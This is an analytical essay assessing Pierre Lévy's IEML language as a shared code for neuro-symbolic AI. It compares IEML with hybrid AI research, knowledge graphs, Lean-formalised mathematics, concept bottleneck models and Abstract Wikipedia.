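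Noam Chomsky made a similar argument about nested English sentences in 1957. Course slides from the French research laboratory Lattice point out that a regular language can have a non-regular part, so finding one non-regular pattern in English doesn't prove that English as a whole is non-regular. This objection doesn't apply to IEML, because its grammar rules out every sentence with unmatched parentheses.

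The claim does hold for the dictionary, because any finite set of words is regular. It would also hold for sentences if the grammar limited how deeply they could nest. Elsewhere, as in INTLEKT's *IEML Grammar*, "completely regular" seems to mean only that the grammar has no exceptions. The mistake does little harm, since programming languages also nest brackets without limit and computers parse them easily.

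Lévy's claim that each concept has only one expression has a more serious problem. It can be true of the dictionary, where he decides what each word means, but users write their own sentences. If one clinic defines burnout as exhaustion caused by work and another defines it as loss of interest in work, they will write different IEML sentences, and no algebra can decide whether they mean the same condition. Because both sentences use the same dictionary, a program can show where the definitions differ, which it couldn't do with two bare identifiers, but people would still have to settle the disagreement.

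### The architecture from 2022 to 2024

In the system the 2022 essay describes, people do most of the conceptual work. Modellers write categories in the IEML editor, and annotators use them to label training data. Neural networks then learn to sort new text, images and sound into the same categories. The results go into a knowledge base organised as a network of concepts, and other neural networks turn its contents into text, pictures or instructions for robots. If the knowledge base reveals errors or inconsistencies, the annotators and modellers revise the labels or the concepts.

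The October 2023 essay for INTLEKT gives more of this work to neural models. One model would translate between natural language and IEML, so that people could inspect and edit the concepts in their own language. Another would link the concepts to the data, classifying incoming data and generating new material from prompts written in IEML. Each community would keep its own network of concepts and exchange parts of it with others.

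In his 2024 talk, Lévy adds that neural models could turn an informal description of a domain into a formal model and use IEML prompts behind the scenes, so a layperson would have nothing to learn. He also expects neural networks to learn better from IEML concepts than from fragments of words, though in the 2022 keynote he described this as research he still intended to do.

INTLEKT's *What is IEML ?* (2023) outlines a medical application that would combine IEML with machine learning and follow FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data. To illustrate, suppose a patient tells a doctor, "I hear voices at night." A neural model would assign the remark to the concept for auditory hallucinations. The doctor would see that concept in English and could correct it. The knowledge base would connect the concept to related symptoms and risk factors. Another clinic using IEML could receive the concept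 with its relations.

### If a model can translate, why translate?

The neural translator is hard to reconcile with Lévy's claim, repeated in the same 2024 talk, that machines cannot use context to resolve ambiguity. To translate "I left my glasses by the bank" into an unambiguous language, a model must first decide which kinds of glasses and bank the speaker means. If it can do that reliably, the ambiguity of English is no longer a strong reason to need IEML. If it can't, its mistakes enter the concept network, where they may look more authoritative than they would in English.

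Lévy's design offers a partial answer, since people can inspect and correct the result. But they would usually inspect a translation back into English, which could hide an error or introduce a new one. In his own storytelling example, the English mentions "joyful laughter", while the IEML has happy smiles and caresses. He calls the English a literary translation, which is reasonable for a bedtime story but not for a medical record. Lévy does not say how accurately a model can translate in any of his three accounts of the architecture.

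A better reply, again not Lévy's, is that a note only has to be translated correctly once. After a doctor has confirmed that it describes a hallucination, other programs can use the stored concept without interpreting the note again. Two hospitals also need to agree on a code, however well their models read English. These are good reasons to have an explicit shared code, but existing medical vocabularies also meet that need. IEML's advantage would have to come from the relations it generates automatically and from allowing exchange between fields that have no common vocabulary.

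Today's language models make the translator more plausible than it was in 2022. A 3,000-word dictionary and a short grammar would fit in a current model's prompt, so the lack of a large IEML training corpus is less of an obstacle. The same progress also makes it easier to match two existing ontologies without a new language between them.

### What a readable label explains

Lévy says in the 2024 talk that neural models based on data labelled in IEML would be more transparent and explainable. The labels themselves would be, but they wouldn't show how the network arrived at them. If the network wrongly labelled a patient's remark as a hallucination, the doctor could see the error but not its cause, which would lie in the network's numerical connections. This would be true whether the network was trained on IEML or English labels.

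Silver and Mitchell argue in *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* that symbols will remain critical to intelligent systems because they characterise the processes beneath them, even though they are not the basic building blocks of thought. On this view, a label can usefully summarise what a network has done without recording how it did it. People also give such summaries when they name what they see.

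The strongest reply on IEML's behalf, which Lévy doesn't spell out, is that people can inspect the reasoning that follows the labelling. If the knowledge base recommends a specialist because the label is "hallucination" and a rule connects hallucinations to psychiatry, a doctor can check and change either the label or the rule. The symbolic part of a decision would therefore be explainable, but the neural part would remain as opaque as before. If a neural model then writes the report, someone also has to check that it matches the knowledge base.

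### What exists, and who uses it

Lévy and his team have built a good part of the symbolic half. By July 2022, according to INTLEKT, IEML had a dictionary in French and English, an open-source parser, and a platform for editing and sharing concepts. The mental-health ontology shows that the language can be used to describe a real subject. On the neural side, Lévy called his IEML_GPT model "a first step" in the November 2023 INTLEKT essay.

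IEML's design changed several times. *ieml grammar short version* (Lévy, 2020) describes four layers: elements, words, sentences and texts. The documentation for the public parser describes topics, facts and theories instead of sentences, and a dictionary of about 3,500 units. Revisions are normal while someone is designing a language, but a universal code must stay stable if people are to store data in it for decades.

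There is little sign of use by others. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the parser's code was last updated in March 2021 and in 2025 had 55 stars (user bookmarks) and 7 copies made for further development. Ecosyste.ms' *IEMLdev / ieml-language* lists 20 stars for the dictionary database, which had then gone more than four years without an update. Ecosyste.ms listed one other public project that depended on the Python package. These figures don't cover use of the web editor or private work at INTLEKT, so they give only a rough idea of interest.

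Lévy has tried to build a community around IEML, including through a free seminar he taught at the Université de Montréal and streamed online in autumn 2019. The Canadian education writer Stephen Downes called one of Lévy's posts "super-interesting but also super-difficult", but he was summarising the idea and hadn't tested it. No one seems to have independently benchmarked IEML against ordinary ontology tools, and no organisation outside Lévy's circle is known to run a system on it. INTLEKT itself says on its home page only that IEML "could become" a semantic coordinate system for the internet.

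Ownership may be another obstacle. The parser is open source, but Lévy says on his blog that IEML is under a provisional patent and belongs to INTLEKT. Organisations may hesitate to store their knowledge in a language that one small company controls. A shared language is also of little use to its first users, who would have to code their concepts in it before there was anyone to exchange them with.

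## How does the proposal compare with other neuro-symbolic work?

IEML has few users, but many researchers share Lévy's wish to combine neural and symbolic AI. In his 2022 INTLEKT essay, he cites Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticising deep learning, and the computer scientists Artur d'Avila Garcez and Luís Lamb. But he disagrees with them about what AI would still lack after the two are combined.

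### What other advocates of hybrids want

Marcus mainly wants AI that follows rules reliably. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) argue that more data won't achieve this. A network computes probabilities over possible outputs, so it may produce one that breaks a rule. A separate symbolic program can prevent that. One of their examples is the distance from Chicago to Tokyo. A chatbot may get it wrong on its own, but it can turn the question into a query for Wolfram Alpha, which computes answers from curated data.

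Belle and Marcus also count chatbots that run code as neuro-symbolic, which makes their position hard to refute. Leading chatbots now routinely run code, so by this definition the industry has already adopted Marcus's view. If the definition requires symbols to be part of the model itself, most of AI's progress has come without neuro-symbolic methods. Belle and Marcus raise the question of which definition is right in a footnote, but leave it open. They also suggest that language models may do well on tasks that appeared in their training but struggle with new ones. Recent proofs by AI make this suggestion look much weaker.

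Garcez and Lamb want knowledge to pass in both directions between networks and logic. In *Neurosymbolic AI: The 3rd Wave* (2020), which Lévy cites, they propose extracting rules from trained networks, reasoning with them, and using the results in further training. Garcez also helped design Logic Tensor Networks, which give each rule a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Suppose the rule is that every healer is a person, and a network gives a score of 0.9 to Tremblay being a healer but only 0.2 to Tremblay being a person. The rule comes out mostly false, and training adjusts the network so that its outputs fit the rule better.

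Neither programme includes a common vocabulary, so Lévy is right that coupling alone doesn't supply one. But Marcus, Garcez and Lamb are mostly trying to make one system reason well, while Lévy is trying to make many systems mutually intelligible, so success at one task is little evidence of success at the other. Belle and Marcus ask whether the field needs a unified mathematical language, and they lean towards a diversity of methods. But the language they have in mind is a formalism for building AI systems, not a dictionary of concepts.

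### Should people build knowledge in at all?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), thinks general methods of search and learning usually end up outperforming hand-built knowledge. *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) reviews chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers built in what they knew about the problem. This helped for a while, but the general methods overtook it as computers got faster. Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are too complex to write down, and that researchers should build in only the methods for discovering them.

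Lévy chose the meanings of about 3,000 words by hand, which is the sort of work Sutton warns against. Cyc, a project that began in 1984 to write common-sense knowledge as logical rules, is a discouraging precedent. It never became the basis of general AI, although Belle and Marcus think ideas from it could still make language models more trustworthy.

However, Sutton's lesson is about how machines become capable. Better networks haven't replaced postcodes or units of measurement, because people use those to agree with one another. So his argument counts heavily against Lévy's claim that AI needs IEML to advance, but it hardly affects the case for IEML as a code for exchanging records. Sutton himself criticized language models in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, for imitating people instead of learning from their own experience.

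The linguist Shalom Lappin's *Neuro-symbolic Models in AI* (2025) distinguishes hybrids that inject symbols into a network or its training data from "federative" ones, in which a network passes its output to a separate reasoning program. Injection has mostly disappointed. When researchers added syntactic trees to BERT, accuracy on a standard set of language tests usually rose by only 1% to 2%. Lappin adds that such gains tend to shrink when the plain network gets more training data, as Sutton would expect.

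Federative systems did better. In one, a network reads the digits in pictures of sudoku grids and a logic program learns what makes a grid valid. It needed much less training data than purely neural systems and handled rotated images better. In another experiment, researchers had language models translate problems such as finding the shortest route through several cities into code for a mathematical solver. GPT-4o improved greatly, but Llama 3.1 did poorly even with the solver, possibly because a solver can only work with the translation it receives. A model translating English into IEML would face the same problem.

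Lévy's design combines the federative and injection approaches. His separate knowledge base is federative, and Lappin's evidence for such systems is mildly encouraging. Lévy also expects networks to learn better from data labelled in IEML, which is a form of injection, and the record for injection is weaker. Lappin calls the advantage of federative systems a conjecture, and most of the networks he discusses are now old.

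### Reliability: looking up facts

A company database like Lévy's offers a fair test of whether explicit concepts make answers more reliable. Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob (2023), who worked for the data company data.world, gave GPT-4 business questions about an insurance database. It answered 16.7% correctly when it queried the database directly and 54.2% when it queried a knowledge graph of the same data. Allemang and Sequeda (2024) then added a program that checked each query against the ontology. If a query looked up the salary of an address, for instance, such a program could return an error because only employees have salaries, and the model would try again. Accuracy rose to about 72%, and another 8% of answers were "I don't know".

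data.world sells knowledge-graph software, and newer models may need less help. Still, the second experiment is good evidence for Lévy's view that relations between categories are useful in themselves. The researchers got this result with an ordinary Semantic Web ontology, however, so it gives no reason to prefer IEML.

Graphs are less helpful when software has to build them from text. In *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, Han, Shomer, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared models that searched ordinary passages with models that searched graphs extracted from the same passages. Passages generally worked better for questions about a single detail, and some graph methods worked better for questions that combined several facts. Models that relied only on the extracted relations did worse, partly because about a third of the answers were missing from the graph. Lévy's plan to have neural models fill the knowledge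 base risks the same omissions, whatever language the concepts are in.

### Reliability: checking proofs

Lean, a programming language for mathematics, can check a whole argument. For example, to prove that adding 2 to an even number gives another even number, a person or a model writes a definition (n is even if n = k + k for some whole number k), the claim, and a proof. The proof must give a number that, added to itself, makes n + 2. If a model proposes k + 2, Lean rejects the proof and reports where it fails. The model can then try k + 1, which Lean accepts whether the model found it by reasoning or by luck. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combines a language model with a search through formal proofs in this way.

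On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, each with a Lean version. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* traces the conjecture to Leslie Valiant in 1979. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The formulas for bigger tables have many more terms. Mathematicians know a shortcut for the determinant, but Valiant conjectured that there is none for the permanent.

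Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic's model proved that the number of additions and multiplications for a table with n rows must grow at least as fast as exp(c(log n)^(4/3)), where c is a positive constant. This eventually exceeds every polynomial, since n^k equals exp(k log n). OpenAI's model proved a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3, which still settles the conjecture. Aaronson says the Lean versions certify the proofs well beyond what a journal would normally demand.

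This gives some support to both Sutton and Marcus, because the models learned how to find proofs, as Sutton would want, and people designed the rules for checking them, as Marcus would want. It is also strong evidence for explicit layers in general.

It is not evidence for IEML, because IEML can't check whether a claim is true. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians, illustrates the difference between a well-formed statement and a true one. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. If someone writing this in Lean forgets to exclude zero, the statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the false statement as well formed but rejects any attempt to prove it. IEML has no equivalent of proof checking, so its editor could accept a grammatical sentence saying that hallucinations are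 a symptom of a broken leg.

Even Lean can't check whether a formal statement is the one people meant. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code in around 38 of those doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all, though OpenAI never said it did. People have to read the definitions and the statement to find this out.

### The cost of formal modelling

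Lévy said in 2022 that nobody could automate the work of turning expert knowledge into a formal model. In mathematics, AI agents now do most of this work. One example is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that staff directing dozens of AI agents translated it into Lean in 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of code. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that before such agents existed, 15 people spent six years formalising the Feit–Thompson theorem, one important part of the classification.

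The agents had two advantages that Lévy's knowledge engineers lacked. Specialists had already written the knowledge down and defined their terms, so nobody had to interview them. Lean could also reject a wrong step immediately, so an agent could fail thousands of times without taking up anyone's time. The project exposed a flaw in a published argument, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes a different proof of the result.

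Mathematicians sometimes define the same term differently. 韩 describes an earlier project, led from Tsinghua University, whose AI system reconciled conflicting definitions in two classic texts and referred doubtful cases to people. Mathematicians can prove that two definitions are equivalent, or show exactly where they differ and what follows, but no proof can settle which of two clinics has the right definition of burnout.

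The same difficulty affects checking. The formal statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena calls the successful proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. A psychiatric ontology gets no such confirmation. Software can find contradictions in it, but two incompatible ontologies may each be free of them.

Law lies in between, because it has written rules but leaves room for interpretation. Lawyers and programmers worked together to formalise French family benefits in Catala, a programming language for legislation, and found a bug in the official software. AI agents could probably draft much of such a model today. They could also draft a medical ontology from guidelines and textbooks, which would remove much of the cost Lévy complained about. Specialists would still have to decide whether the categories suit their patients.

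This helps explicit modelling but weakens one argument for IEML, because IEML's automatic links save less time if an agent can write similar links in any ontology language overnight.

### Readable concepts inside networks

Concept bottleneck models test Lévy's expectation that named concepts make networks more transparent and help them learn. Koh, Nguyen, Tang and colleagues (2020) trained networks to score 112 named features of a bird, such as wing colour and beak shape, and then predict its species from those scores alone. The best version got 19.9% of the birds wrong, against 17.5% for an ordinary network. On knee X-rays, where the concepts were signs of arthritis that radiologists look for, the models did slightly better than an ordinary network, and one version matched it with about a quarter of the training data. Correcting two of the concepts by hand reduced the typical error by about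 a quarter.

Named concepts can therefore help a network learn, at least when specialists choose concepts that suit the task. They also let a doctor correct a particular mistake. These results are more encouraging for Lévy than those with syntactic trees. But ordinary medical terms were enough, and nobody has shown that IEML expressions would work better.

A readable name can also be misleading. Marconato, Teso and colleagues (2023), whose work Belle and Marcus cite as a warning, give the example of a self-driving car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. A network that confuses the two will still stop every time, so training never corrects it. The confusion becomes dangerous when engineers reuse the network in an ambulance that may drive through red lights. This complicates Lévy's proposal because he wants communities to reuse each other's concepts. Two systems could share the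 IEML expression for "pedestrian" while their networks respond to different things.

Explicit steps aren't always understandable either. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) reports that the Lean version of Anthropic's 70-page VP ≠ VNP proof is about 73,000 lines long. Anyone can inspect any line, but very few people will learn from the lines why the theorem is true.

Meta's *Large Concept Models* (2024) describes a language model that predicts the next sentence, whereas an ordinary one predicts the next word fragment. It represents each sentence as a "concept", a long list of numbers designed to be similar across 200 languages. The model summarised texts well in languages it had not been trained to summarise. This supports Lévy's hunch that AI can benefit from working with units larger than word fragments, but the model doesn't use an explicit language, and people can't read its "concepts" any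 more than they can read the rest of the network.

### A shared language of meaning

Mathematicians are already building something close to what Lévy wants, within their own field. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a Lean version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Permanent tags connect the code to the text mathematicians already know. People and AI agents can import the library's definitions into new proofs, so every project that uses it starts from the same ones.

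A common formal language doesn't guarantee a useful library, though. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) argue that formal code has little value if nobody uses it. They describe a team that received AI-generated Lean code for its theorem on sphere packing in eight dimensions and found it easier to start again than to clean the code up. Both the team and the AI wrote in Lean, so the problem was how the code organised the mathematics. Two IEML ontologies could be just as hard to combine, even if they share a dictionary and grammar.

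Abstract Wikipedia is the closest comparison outside mathematics. Denny Vrandečić, a co-founder of Wikidata, proposed it so that editors could write an article once and have software produce it in many languages. An editor might record that San Francisco is the fourth-largest city in California by filling in slots for the city, the rank and the state. Functions for each language would turn the entry into a sentence, using Wikidata for the concepts and words. If the next census changed the city's rank, an editor could update the entry once to correct the sentence in every language.

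The Wikimedia Foundation approved the project in 2020 and opened Wikifunctions, the public library of functions behind it, in 2023. In 2025 it began letting Wikipedia editors use these functions in ordinary articles, starting with the edition in Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana. At the end of that year it was still developing the system for whole abstract articles. Progress has been slow for a project with paid staff, an enormous existing database and volunteers around the world, all of which IEML lacks.

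In 2022 a group of Google engineers who had worked on the project as fellows advised the Foundation to settle on one system for generating sentences. The Foundation's team preferred to let the community work out its own, partly because a small group of Western designers might build their assumptions into a system meant for everyone. This concern applies more strongly to IEML, since one French-speaking philosopher chose its basic categories. Lévy would answer that his dictionary is only a starting point from which communities can build any ontology they like. But Wikidata's editors add concepts as people need them, and can debate and change them later. Anyone who wants to revise one of IEML's 3,000 words also has to deal with everything other people have already written with it.
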